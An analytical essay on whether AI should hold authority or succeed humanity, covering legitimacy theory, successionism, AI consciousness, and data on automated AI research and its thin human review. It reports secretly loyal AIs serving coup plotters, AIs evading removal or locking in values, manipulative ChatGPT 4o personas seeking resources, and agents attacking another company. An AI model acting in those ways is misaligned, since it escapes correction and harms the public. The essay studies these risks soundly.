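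People might be able to judge the AI by its record. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, compares such an AI with a central bank. Legislators may not follow all of a bank's reasoning, but they can see whether it met its inflation target. But a superintelligence could change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it. It could also anticipate and influence the measures people used to judge it. Rost thinks Raz's theory is the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, but also thinks the difficulties increase with the gap in ability.

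The theory may also misdescribe democratic authority, as *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues. A citizen who understood economics better than the legislature might do more good by ignoring a tax law, but most people would say that the law still applied. If that is right, a decision can bind people because of how they made it together, and an AI's better performance would not give its decisions that kind of authority.

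### Decisions that people can't follow

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), presents an objection to rule by algorithm that doesn't depend on AI seizing power. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and limit how people can take part in them. He adapts an argument for epistocracy that Estlund had described as a threat:

1. There are standards for judging the outcomes of public decisions that don't depend on how anyone made them.
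2. Some decision-makers know better than others which decisions will meet those standards.
3. Decisions are more likely to be legitimate if those decision-makers have most or all of the power.
4. So power should go to them.

If algorithms know more than people, the argument supports letting algorithms decide. Danaher objects that legitimacy depends on procedures as well as outcomes. A trial that mistreated witnesses would be objectionable even if the mistreatment made its verdicts more accurate. Algorithms could likewise improve outcomes while leaving people unable to understand or influence the decisions that govern them.

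Danaher distinguishes this problem, which he calls opacity, from the secret collection of data. Publishing a system's records might end the secrecy, but people might still be unable to follow its reasoning. Keeping a human in the process wouldn't necessarily help. A tax official might have the power to cancel an algorithm's decision to prosecute someone but no way to tell when to use it. Danaher is pessimistic about the remedies, and thinks both resisting algocracy and accommodating it would risk other things people value.

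*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations to the public. It adds that algorithms don't seem to have such obligations in the way human officials do. However, the people who install an algorithm do have them. A judge who let a program choose a sentence would still owe the prisoner an explanation. In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case that Rost discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a secret commercial program that predicted reoffending, but barred them from letting it determine sentences.

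Rost thinks superintelligence would be a harder case, because people might be unable to follow its reasoning even if they could see all of it. He expects this to be normal, since a system that reasoned only in ways people could follow would lose much of its advantage. People can sometimes check an answer without understanding how the system found it, so Rost may be too pessimistic. But they might be unable to check the decisions where its greater ability mattered most.

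### A company's own work and the public's risk

Many decisions in AI development belong to the company doing the work. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) applies the law of agency to AI. Under that law, an agent gets its actual authority from the principal, the person or organisation it acts for. A company that lets an AI allocate its chips or choose its experiments gives the AI authority much as it would a human manager. For such decisions, superior ability is an excellent reason to appoint the AI. Estlund's and Danaher's objections have little force here, because they concern decisions that the state imposes on people. The relevant questions are whether the AI does the job better, how much harm its mistakes could do, and whether the company can dismiss it.

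But a company can't delegate authority it doesn't have. A patient can let a surgeon take risks with the patient's own life, but can't consent on behalf of the neighbours. A company that trains a system that might escape, or releases one that could help someone make a biological weapon, endangers people who never agreed to the risk. Estlund's question then applies to the company's executives as well as to its AI. In *Lecture I: Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks on what basis AI companies can consider themselves democratically authorised to pursue such a disruptive technology. The company would lack that authorisation whether its executives or an AI made the decisions. A legislature might supply it by setting limits on risk, and could let an AI make some decisions within those limits, as it lets a central bank set interest rates.

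The line between the two kinds of decision depends on who bears the risk, not on where the work happens. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents attacked another company, Hugging Face. A choice can also become public later. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) points out that if an AI becomes the standard way to do something, its alignment may coerce people who have to use it. A company's choice of values for a model might look like product design until employers and tax offices required everyone to use that model.

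### Who would lose a say

When AI makes the important public decisions, people lose their say in them, even if the AI governs well. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the quality of decisions may matter more than who makes them. Countries don't let children vote, nobody holds a referendum on how to treat cancer, and voters already leave most decisions to representatives. These comparisons have limits, because children grow up, patients can refuse treatment, and voters can dismiss their representatives.

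His more original reply is that human control might disenfranchise far more beings than AI control would. If digital minds can have interests, they may make up most of the future beings that do, and people might ignore them completely. He cites Bostrom's estimate that digital minds could outnumber people by a quadrillion to one, but warns against taking the figure literally. He argues that if AIs were more likely than people to consider those minds, putting AIs in charge could benefit billions of beings for every human who lost a vote. He also thinks that digital minds with political rights would eventually gain control because they would outnumber people, so people could prevent a handover only by denying them those rights.

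If digital minds have interests, ignoring them would be a terrible wrong. But having interests doesn't give anyone a right to rule, and the law can protect children and animals without giving them votes. The AIs in charge might also neglect other digital minds, as human governments have often neglected other humans. So the argument for putting AIs in charge depends on their being more considerate than people, which doesn't follow from the number of digital minds alone.

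Giving digital minds equal votes would cause a further problem because they can be copied. In a country with 50 million voters, a company could win any election by making 50 million and one copies of an AI that shared its opinions. Limits on copying could prevent this, but people would have to impose them before the copies had a majority. Unlike existing groups without a vote, digital minds also don't have to exist, so people who create them in large numbers would be choosing who governs their children.

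### Removal and lock-in

Rost divides accountability into three parts. People must be able to see what an institution does, make it explain itself, and punish or replace those responsible. In a central bank these can fail separately, since a bank that explains its reasoning poorly may still answer to a legislature that can replace its governor. With a superintelligence, all three parts would depend on people's ability to evaluate what it was doing, so they would tend to fail together. Rost considers a single AI and acknowledges that several systems checking one another might do better.

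It is also unclear who would answer for the AI's mistakes. Courts cannot imprison an AI, and a company could blame it for decisions that no human had made. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) warns that, without reasons, identifiable authors and a real chance of reconsideration, rule by algorithm becomes "governance by no one". A law could hold a named executive liable, which would give that person a strong motive to keep a veto over the AI's decisions.

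*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate authority must be conditional, and that deference to a supposed superintelligence would become unconditional because nobody would seem qualified to resist it. But people can remove a ruler who is cleverer than they are. Voters regularly dismiss governments without proving their policies wrong. They could keep the same right over an AI, provided it couldn't evade dismissal or talk them out of it.

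A time limit might help. In emergencies, the Roman Senate could have a dictator appointed for up to six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. Rost observes that Roman dictators lived among people who expected them to give up power and could make them suffer if they didn't. An AI might face no such pressure. And if it was better than people at everything, every extension of its term or powers would look like an improvement.

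An AI that nobody could remove might lock in its own values. Bentham's Bulldog replies that humans have also locked in harmful institutions for very long periods, and he doubts that keeping humans in charge is less risky than putting AI in charge, when power could later pass either way. But once people hand over control, they may be unable to regain it without the AI's cooperation. Waiting lets them hand over later and so keeps more options open, unless some people use the time to make their own rule permanent.

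*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that AI could create "infinitely stable dictatorships". A ruler with an army of obedient machines wouldn't depend on human soldiers to follow orders, and could leave the machines instructions to carry out after the ruler's death.

### Whoever controls the AI

An AI with authority might serve a few people, who would gain its abilities whether or not they were wise. Arguments about an AI's authority usually assume instead that it would use its own judgement. In their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) recounts, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that someone could make AI systems secretly loyal to one person or group. The systems might pretend to uphold the law while advancing their controllers' interests, and an entire AI workforce could derive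 from a few compromised systems. Davidson and his colleagues consider the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk, especially leaders who have replaced their employees with loyal AIs.

Replacing employees matters because a coup normally needs many helpers, and any of them might refuse. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that everyone cooperates is

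$$0.95^{100} \approx 0.6\%.$$

If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, the chance rises to about 77%. Such a plot could begin inside a company without any obvious crime. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next system and gradually start using it to gain power for themselves.

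A small lead could also grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that if growth is faster than exponential, whoever is ahead pulls further ahead even when everyone follows the same path. Suppose one group's resources are proportional to $1/(10-t)$ after $t$ years, and a rival is one year further along the same curve. The rival's resources are then larger by a factor of

$$\frac{10-t}{9-t}.$$

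The rival starts 11% ahead. With ordinary exponential growth, that lead would stay at 11%, but here the rival has twice as much after eight years and eleven times as much after 8.9 years. No real economy could follow this curve all the way, but a temporary lead might be enough to win a conflict or buy out competitors.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power doesn't prove people will lose control permanently. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why courts, rivals and other means of correction would fail. The report on coups gives part of an explanation. Employees and soldiers can check power by refusing orders, and loyal AIs would remove that check. Courts and foreign governments might still intervene, but perhaps not in time.

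Keeping humans in charge offers little protection if only a handful of them are in charge. An AI that obeys every order would be the ideal tool for a coup, but one that refuses whatever it thinks wrong would be taking some authority for itself. A limited right of refusal might be the best compromise. A soldier can refuse an unlawful order without gaining any right to command the army, and an AI could refuse to help with a coup while people kept the power to set its goals and replace it. But the company that trains the AI also determines what it will refuse, so the public would be safe only if outsiders could inspect that training and stop it.

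## Would a successor be worth having?

Someone could accept every objection to AI authority and still think the world would be better with an AI in charge, because a ruler with no right to power can still govern well. Successionists say this of a successor intelligence, an AI that takes over humanity's role in determining the future. Whether they are right depends on what the AI would be like. Whether it should exist is a separate question from whether it should rule, since an AI might have a life well worth living and govern terribly, or govern wisely without feeling anything.

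People also use "successor" for different arrangements. In a replacement, humans die out or dwindle to a few small communities, and AIs inherit the rest. In coexistence, both survive and each has its own property or territory. In joint rule, people and AIs make the important decisions together.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett expects something like coexistence. He thinks even AIs with their own aims will mostly seek legal rights instead of overthrowing governments. They could then take jobs and trade their labour for property, and people would gain from the trade. However, trade protects people only while the AIs would lose more by robbing them than by paying them. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a deal, published by Forethought, that would divide space instead, with present human values governing the region around us. In Faggella's podcast episode *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization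 is the “Successor”*, Joe Carlsmith's preferred successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI to think more clearly, which is hardly a succession because people stay in charge.

The arrangements differ most in the consequences of a mistake. If people replaced themselves with AIs that turned out to have no experiences, nobody would be left to regret it, whereas living alongside the same AIs would only waste some resources. Replacement therefore requires much stronger evidence that the AIs have experiences than coexistence does.

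### Consciousness

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels in which nobody was conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland with no children. The comparison relies on the common view that nothing can be good unless it is good for someone, and that only a being with experiences counts as someone. Faggella wants a successor that carries on the "flame" of consciousness for the same reason.

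Some philosophers think a life can contain goods that don't depend on experience, such as knowledge, achievement and getting what one wants. If they are right, an unconscious AI that made great discoveries might have a good life of a sort. Alexandre Erler responds with a thought experiment in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024). Suppose you could live many extra years, but only as a kind of sleepwalker, unaware of anything you did. You might acquire vast knowledge or play the piano brilliantly. Erler thinks few of us would want those years, even to finish a novel that nobody would ever consciously read.

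The thought experiment is persuasive because it compares the extra unconscious years with death. Someone indifferent between the two seems to think the unconscious years are worth nothing. Someone who slightly preferred the unconscious years, perhaps for the sake of the novel, could say that an unconscious successor would be better than none, but that is a weak reason for humanity to let one replace it.

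Consciousness isn't enough either, since a conscious being can be miserable. A worthwhile successor would need a life that was good for it, and people would have to be able to tell whether it was.

Researchers can't yet tell whether an AI is conscious. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a "global workspace" that makes information available to many specialised parts of a system at once. They checked AI systems of the time for these features and found no strong candidate for consciousness, but also no obvious technical barrier to building one. This method can show what a theory implies about a system, but not which theory is true. It also assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which some philosophers deny.

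Asking the AI is no more reliable, because language models have learned from countless human descriptions of experience. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed keeping an AI from learning anything about consciousness and seeing whether it arrives at the idea by itself, but companies train their models on too much human writing for this test to work. In 2025 Anthropic tried a more direct experiment, inserting a concept into a model's internal activity and asking whether the model noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 identified the concept about 20% of the time. This is evidence that a model can sometimes monitor its own states, but a system might do that without feeling anything.

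A utilitarian might deal with uncertainty about AI consciousness by calculating expected welfare. Suppose an AI has a 70% chance of being conscious and, if it is, gets twice as much welfare as people do from the same resources. Its expected welfare from those resources is then 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 times that of people. However, nobody has measured the welfare of an AI, so the factor of two is a guess. Replacing people with such AIs would also carry a 30% chance of Bostrom's empty Disneyland, a world of advanced technology with nobody conscious to benefit from it.

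### Good values

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked when an AI that wasn't aligned with us would still be a good successor. He warned against confusing this with the question of whether an AI deserves our sympathy. An AI might be able to suffer, and so deserve kind treatment, yet want things that would make the universe worse. Christiano feared that compassionate people would argue for the AI's welfare and end up endorsing whatever it chose to do.

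He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If an aligned AI is worth 1 and extinction 0, the successor's value $v$ must satisfy

$$v > 0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9.$$

Christiano guessed, with great uncertainty, that what unaligned AIs did for their own ends might be valuable enough to make up for 25% of what we would lose by building them. He said further thought could move that figure to zero or above 90%.

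People who are hopeful about AI's values tend to think of AIs as children. Christiano thought it just as accurate to think of them as corporations, and imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the galaxies in pursuit of something like profit. Companies will be able to build AIs that seem very lovable. If people sympathised with every such AI, anyone who doubted that these AIs should inherit the universe would seem cruel.

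Still, he thought some unaligned AIs would be good successors, and argued for this from the golden rule. Most of us think it would be wrong to mistreat people on another planet just because we could. If an AI's values came from much the same kind of process as ours, we might owe it similar consideration, and the fact that we arrived first would be a poor reason not to let it have the universe.

Christiano imagined people simulating the evolution of life until a civilisation appeared, then giving it control of their world. If every civilisation did this, they would in effect exchange homes, and all of them would avoid the risk of extinction from building an AI they couldn't align. Selfish civilisations could cheat by accepting a new home without giving up the old one, so each civilisation would test the simulated one and hand over control only if the simulated one would have done the same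 for others. Christiano wanted to show that a successor with an alien origin could be acceptable, though he didn't think anyone could build an AI this way. His argument gives little support for handing control to systems that companies train to be useful products.

One of Christiano's readers objected that people would welcome such a civilisation only if they expected its values to agree with theirs at some level, which would make it aligned after all. The disagreement is mostly about the word "aligned". Christiano used it to mean that an AI tries to do what its operator wants, so a kind civilisation that took orders from nobody would not qualify. The reader's point is still useful because it identifies decency, rather than obedience, as the quality people would look for.

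Other readers thought Christiano's scale left out the worst possibilities. An AI indifferent to suffering might create vast numbers of workers that suffered, if that made them more efficient, and this would be worse than extinction. Even an AI that harmed nobody directly might occupy planets where other valuable life would have appeared.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* is more optimistic. It suggests that many people are pessimistic because they imagine an AI obsessed with paperclips, and it finds no clear reason to expect unaligned AIs to be less conscious than aligned ones. In a reply beneath it, a critic says he doesn't expect most future beings to exist because the economy needs them. If they did exist as workers, an economy might create similar numbers of them whatever its rulers valued. But if rulers create minds mainly because they think such lives are good, most of the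 value of the future depends on what the rulers care about. Still, the critic concedes that none of his considerations makes a clear and strong case that unaligned AIs would be less valuable.

Christiano concluded that people should strongly prefer an aligned AI over an unaligned one, even if the unaligned one would probably be a good successor. With an aligned AI, they could take more time to decide and still choose a successor later. He regarded a good successor as a "Plan B" in case alignment proved too difficult.

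### Continuity with human culture

Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça propose a similar fallback in a 2024 paper. As Erler explains, they want AI successors as insurance, ready to carry on if climate change or a pandemic destroyed humanity, but they don't think replacement would be ideal. This purpose makes continuity with us valuable, because a successor that remembered our languages, finished our projects and had our better qualities would save something that would otherwise be lost.

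Insurance of this kind can't cover every disaster. If a rogue superintelligence killed everyone, it could probably also stop the successors from taking over. Lavazza and Vilaça reply that a network of successors might already exist and be able to fight back. But Erler points out that AIs able to defeat a rogue superintelligence should also be able to stop it from killing us. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest that the rogue AI might itself be a tolerable successor. Erler thinks this is unlikely, because people would have designed it as a tool, and such a tool might, for example, give everyone cancer to find a cure faster.

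Individual people, as well as their culture, might survive in a successor. On one influential theory, a person survives as long as there is a strong enough chain of connected memories, beliefs and desires. If an AI had your memories and continued your plans, you might survive as that AI. Erler calls human extinction "benign" if it happens this way, because the species would disappear but the individuals in it would not. On some assumptions, a person could survive as an AI that isn't conscious, but Erler doesn't find those assumptions persuasive and doubts that such survival would be worth much.

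Cultural continuity without consciousness seems worth even less. A library preserves a culture, but nobody would accept a universe of unread libraries as a substitute for people. An AI also inherits our worse qualities, because human writing is full of cruelty and propaganda. Someone would have to choose what to pass on. But a successor isn't disqualified just because it differs from us. Vox observes that humans have always changed themselves, and that even the agricultural diet reshaped our jaws. Our biological descendants a million years from now may share little of our culture.

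Lavazza and Vilaça's proposal is much stronger if the successors are conscious, so Erler suggests reading it as a case for research into conscious AI. That research would be dangerous too. Bradley and Saad argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2024) that if AIs merit moral consideration, it will be extremely hard to avoid mistreating them while also keeping ourselves safe from them. We might wrong a conscious AI by training it to serve us, but it might endanger us if we left it free.

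### Consent

Even a successor with every good quality could replace humanity against the wishes of everyone alive. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that most people want their children to inherit the future. He thinks successionists could therefore get their way mainly by force or trickery. He adds that people alive today have no right to choose extinction for everyone who might live later, which would make even unanimous consent insufficient.

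Requiring unanimous consent would give every individual a veto, and a majority vote would be little better. If 99% of the world's eight billion people accepted replacement, 80 million would still be forced out of existence or denied descendants. People might instead choose separately. A reader of a critical essay on successionism as an ideology imagines someone who admires an AI's character and decides to leave it as a descendant instead of having a child. This example, like Shiller's proposal, involves no coercion. But as long as some people went on having children, humans and AIs would coexist, so genuine consent makes complete replacement very unlikely.

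Surveys offer only indirect evidence of what people would accept. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. People often give little attention to dangers they feel unable to affect, so the low figure does not necessarily mean that voters accept the risk.

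Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 46% of Americans in August 2026 had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Majorities of Democrats (62%) and Republicans (57%) supported strict regulation. A July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. None of these figures measures support for succession, because people can approve of creating AI, and even trust it, without wanting it to replace them.

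### May people favour their own kind?

Successionists often answer the appeal to consent by accusing people who want to keep the future human of speciesism. The philosopher Peter Singer, who popularised the term, defined it as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others (*Science and Speciesism*). The charge is serious because it compares favouring humans with racism. If two beings can suffer equally, it seems arbitrary to care more about one because of its ancestry or because it is made of cells instead of silicon.

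Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of partiality towards humans in his essay "The Human Prejudice". The philosopher Christopher Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, analyses the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The universe has no point of view, so nothing is important to the universe.
2. Rationality, language and moral agency matter because they matter to us.
3. Being human also matters to us.
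4. So a concern for rational beings has no firmer foundation than a concern for human beings.

Williams then imagined aliens, wiser and better than us, who concluded that the universe would improve if they removed us. He thought philosophers who valued only qualities such as rationality would have trouble explaining why people should resist. He wrote that the question left to ask was "Which side are you on?", and he based the case for resisting on loyalty to one's species, much like the loyalty of a people defending its culture against a power that wants to absorb it.

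A superintelligent AI could take the place of the aliens in Williams's argument. If he is right, people don't have to prove that they are worth more than the AI before refusing to let it replace them. They can accept this argument and still value things besides humanity, and Williams himself wanted human sympathy to extend to other animals.

One objection is that opponents of speciesism don't need a cosmic point of view either. According to the lecture notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a person who thinks humans are no more important than other beings also makes that judgement from a human point of view. This seems right, and Grau grants that Williams has no real argument against someone who doesn't value humanity as such. The defence therefore shows that partiality towards humans needn't be a mistake, but it can't show that a successionist who lacks this partiality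 is mistaken.

The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that racists could defend themselves in the same way, by treating race as a basic reason that needs no further justification. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work. Racists usually do offer justifications, such as false claims about intelligence, which fail when examined, while a concern for humans is often as basic as anything one could cite in support of it. But a racist who stopped giving reasons wouldn't become less objectionable, so being basic isn't enough to make partiality acceptable. It matters more what the partiality permits. Loyalty to one's family can justify feeding one's own children first, but not stealing food from the neighbours' children. Similarly, loyalty to humanity could justify declining to create a successor without justifying cruelty to conscious AIs that already exist.

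Williams also attacked the idea of an impartial observer who takes on everyone's suffering. He thought such an observer would find the suffering unendurable and want to annihilate the planet. Savulescu and Singer object that this observer counts suffering but ignores happiness. Their objection is fair, and a successionist like Shiller would ask the observer to count both.

Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) uses a similar story to defend experiments on animals. It argues that superior aliens with a morality would recognise humans as fellow moral agents and leave them alone. If so, a willingness to eliminate us would be evidence that an AI wasn't worthy of succeeding us. In the comments, the philosopher Robert C. Jones replies that rationality comes in degrees, so moral agency may too. A far more rational being might then see us as we see children. That still wouldn't justify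 eliminating us, since people don't think being more rational entitles them to eliminate children.

The essay on successionism as an ideology defends partiality more bluntly. It compares successionists to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants and drones that have more of whatever you say you like about forests. A machine could maximise any single quality people name as the source of value and leave out everything else they cared about. Complexity, for example, is greatest in random noise under one mathematical definition. The essay concludes that people may defend their part of the universe without proving that they make the best use of it.

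Several readers thought the comparison unfair, since plastic trees are obviously worse than real ones. One reader described a forest with enormous climbable trees, fruit, fireflies and no mosquitoes, and said it could replace many existing forests. The same reader had a stronger objection to the essay's conclusion. If people may pursue their goals without justifying them, so may AI developers, and an AI may claim the whole universe for itself. A right to defend what one has could block the AI's claim, but it wouldn't stop developers from building a successor with their own money, unless others could object to the risk.

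Another reader felt no more attached to humans living 10,000 years from now than to AIs of the same period, and expected neither to share his values. When asked whether he would toss a coin to choose between having a baby and having a robot, he said he would rather spend his time on other things, including robots. People with such preferences would lose nothing they care about if AIs replaced humans, but that doesn't entitle them to decide what happens to everyone else's descendants.

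### Who counts in a replacement

Suppose the same resources could support 10 billion people with a welfare of 50 each, or 100 billion AIs with a welfare of 60 each. On the total view in population ethics, the AIs' world is better because its total welfare is 6,000 billion rather than 500 billion. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Never existing isn't worse for the AIs, so on this view their happiness is no reason to create them.

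The two views give different verdicts on three cases:

| Case | Total view | Person-affecting view |
|---|---|---|
| AIs kill everyone, then live much better lives | Better, if the gain is large enough | Much worse |
| People live out their lives, then happy AIs follow | Better | Worse only through living people's disappointment |
| People live out their lives, then unconscious AIs follow | Much worse | Worse only through living people's disappointment |

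The first row is a strong objection to the total view, because most of us think killing everyone would be monstrous no matter how happy the killers became. A totalist can add rules against killing, but those rules don't follow from the total view itself. The other two rows count against the person-affecting view, which implies that an empty future is almost as good as one full of joy, as long as the last people die content. Shiller's climate example raises the same problem.

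A person-affecting view can even favour taking risks with AI. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of those alive. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all these deaths. If we count only the survival of people now alive, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. On the total view, which also counts trillions of potential future lives, a far smaller reduction would justify waiting.

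Coexistence could satisfy both views fairly well. The sun is one of at least 100 billion stars in our galaxy. If AIs could use the others, a totalist would lose almost nothing by leaving the solar system to people, and nobody would have to die. Even the view most favourable to succession therefore gives little reason for complete replacement. The practical difficulty is that people would have to trust the AIs to keep the agreement.

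### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit asks why successionism, the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir, might spread, and mostly sets aside whether it is true. He thinks AI development causes painful tension, especially among people who work on it. They know the arguments that AI could be catastrophic but want to think of themselves as good. They may also grieve at the prospect of becoming obsolete, fear being on the wrong side of history, and have learned to associate technology with progress. In his view, successionism relieves all this discomfort at once because it lets them see themselves as heroes and see being replaced by AI as an achievement.

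He thinks such an ideology can emerge without anyone designing it. People recombine ideas that are already popular, such as contempt for human failings, the fight against prejudice, the image of AIs as children and the belief in inevitable progress. The combinations that relieve the most tension then spread. This account is plausible, but he offers examples rather than measurements. Researchers could test it by checking whether AI developers who feel more conflict about their work are more likely to become successionists.

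Even if the account is correct, it doesn't refute successionism, and Shiller's argument would still need an answer. A patient may believe an operation will succeed because the thought is comforting, and the operation may still succeed. The belief that humans should always stay in charge is comforting too, and a similar account could explain its popularity. But if people would adopt successionism whether or not it was true, its growing popularity among AI researchers is no reason to believe it.

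Kulveit accepts this and gives his objections to the view itself in an appendix. He says successionists often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be good, then act as if they had shown that the likely form would be. He also thinks humanity could become much wiser before it decides.

Kulveit's account identifies a particular problem with asking people to consent to AI succession, which is that AIs can now also spread the idea. He reports that some ChatGPT 4o personas persuaded users to give them resources, form emotional attachments and argue for AI rights, though few people would want that model to run the future. A more capable AI could probably persuade many more people that it deserved to succeed them, even if it were no more deserving than 4o.

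## How far has the handover gone, and can it still be refused?

Asking people to consent to a handover makes sense only while they could still refuse it. Pistillo and colleagues think little time is left. They write that the leading companies expect to complete the handover between 2027 and 2028, citing a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and OpenAI's plan to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These sources support a weaker claim. OpenAI could build such a researcher and still have people choose its projects and approve its results, so meeting that target wouldn't complete the handover.

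### Execution

AI systems now do most of the execution. Anthropic says Claude was writing more than 90% of the code merged into its codebase by November 2026. The figure had been over 80% in May. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrects a popular post that misread the May figure as a share of the staff. The figure is a share of the code, which is also different from a share of the work. An engineer who spends a morning deciding what to build and then has Claude write a thousand lines has done much of the work without writing any of the code.

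OpenAI measures how long its agents run. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that by mid-August they were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human research. Infobae gives a figure of 5.7 for October, but per researcher per calendar day, including weekends. If researchers work five days a week, that is about eight agent-workdays per human workday, so comparing 3.1 with 5.7 may understate the growth. Neither number measures output, since an agent can run all day without achieving anything.

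The most informative measure is a scale from Epoch AI, which rates how independently AI does a piece of work. It runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5. The upper levels are:

- **AL3, "collaborates".** AI does large parts of the task under close human direction.
- **AL4, "leads".** AI does most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result.
- **AL5, fully autonomous.** AI identifies a problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution without anyone's involvement.

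Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that, by Anthropic's measurements, more than 90% of the company's AI research and development in August was at AL3 or above. Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, but had not reached AL5 in any area the company measured.

Anthropic made these estimates itself, from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method and that having AI rate AI's work is risky. A rater that gives AI too much credit would inflate the 26%. But if it made the same mistake in February, the increase since then would still be real.

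An average can also hide the cases that matter most. Suppose a company has ten lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26 of the 100 tasks. AI might lead two or three tasks in every line, with people doing the rest, or it might lead every task in two lines, which would then be nearly autonomous. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report automation levels for each kind of task and to identify any line of research in which AI leads every task.

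### Review

Pistillo and colleagues estimate that people review less than 0.01% of what the agents do. Anthropic's published figures make it possible to check this for one company. Its monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, which is where the total of 50 to 100 million mentioned earlier comes from. People review about 50 of them. The share is therefore between

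$$\frac{50}{100{,}000{,}000} = 0.00005\% \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{50}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.0001\%,$$

or at most one transcript in a million. So the estimate of 0.01% is, if anything, far too generous to Anthropic.

They infer a share of 0.001% to 0.01% for OpenAI from a company post published in March. That is at least ten times Anthropic's share, but the two aren't comparable because OpenAI's figure covers only coding agents and is the share of their sessions that monitors passed on for review.

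Both estimates leave out ordinary supervision, such as an engineer reading an agent's code before merging it. Anthropic must do a good deal of this, because The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90 of its code* reports that human code review has become a bottleneck there. But Anthropic has also admitted that its teams may accept changes they don't fully understand.

A tiny share isn't necessarily a bad sign, because most of what agents do is harmless and, on Anthropic's main platform, a software monitor checks every action before it happens. In August the monitor blocked roughly 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Nobody can tell from this number whether it stopped most of the dangerous actions or only a few.

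The limit of 50 human reviews a week is more worrying. Suppose 200 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts contain something serious. If software ranks them perfectly, people will see a quarter of the serious ones. If it can't tell which are serious, people will see about one every ten weeks. How much human review catches therefore depends on the automated ranking, and Anthropic says it hasn't extensively tested the automated summaries or the human review. In safety monitoring, the company has already handed most of the review to software.

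### Decision-making

Decision-making has changed least. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August. People still set the company's priorities and decided whether to release its systems.

The summary of the Apollo report, however, treats the 26% of work that Claude leads as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions to AI. That doesn't follow, because at AL4 a person still approves the result, and leading the search for a bug is very different from authorising a release. The body of the report says, more accurately, that senior staff still make the consequential decisions.

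The best figures on who decides come from *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper on a Chinese project in which 56 people built a large AI model with the help of agents. The paper's team, which includes researchers at Fudan University, collected records of 769 tasks and asked participants who had proposed each option and who had chosen it. AI proposed 64.6% of the methods, but people made the final choice of method 85.5% of the time. They also made 93.4% of the final decisions about goals and 81.9% of those about what counted as acceptable work.

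These are the participants' own accounts, and people may prefer to remember making the decisions themselves. The person who chooses can also have very little control. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which tends to belong to whoever has the information. A researcher who accepts every method an agent suggests would appear in these records as the one who chose. The records would be more useful if they showed how often people rejected the agents' suggestions.

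Other results suggest that people still contributed a lot. When a task ran into serious difficulty, human help got it moving again 76.0% of the time, and the agent's own efforts did so 23.0% of the time. People usually supplied missing information or diagnosed the problem, and hardly ever took over the work. But in four weeks the typical number of agent actions per human instruction rose from 11.0 to 28.5, so each decision relied on more work that nobody had inspected.

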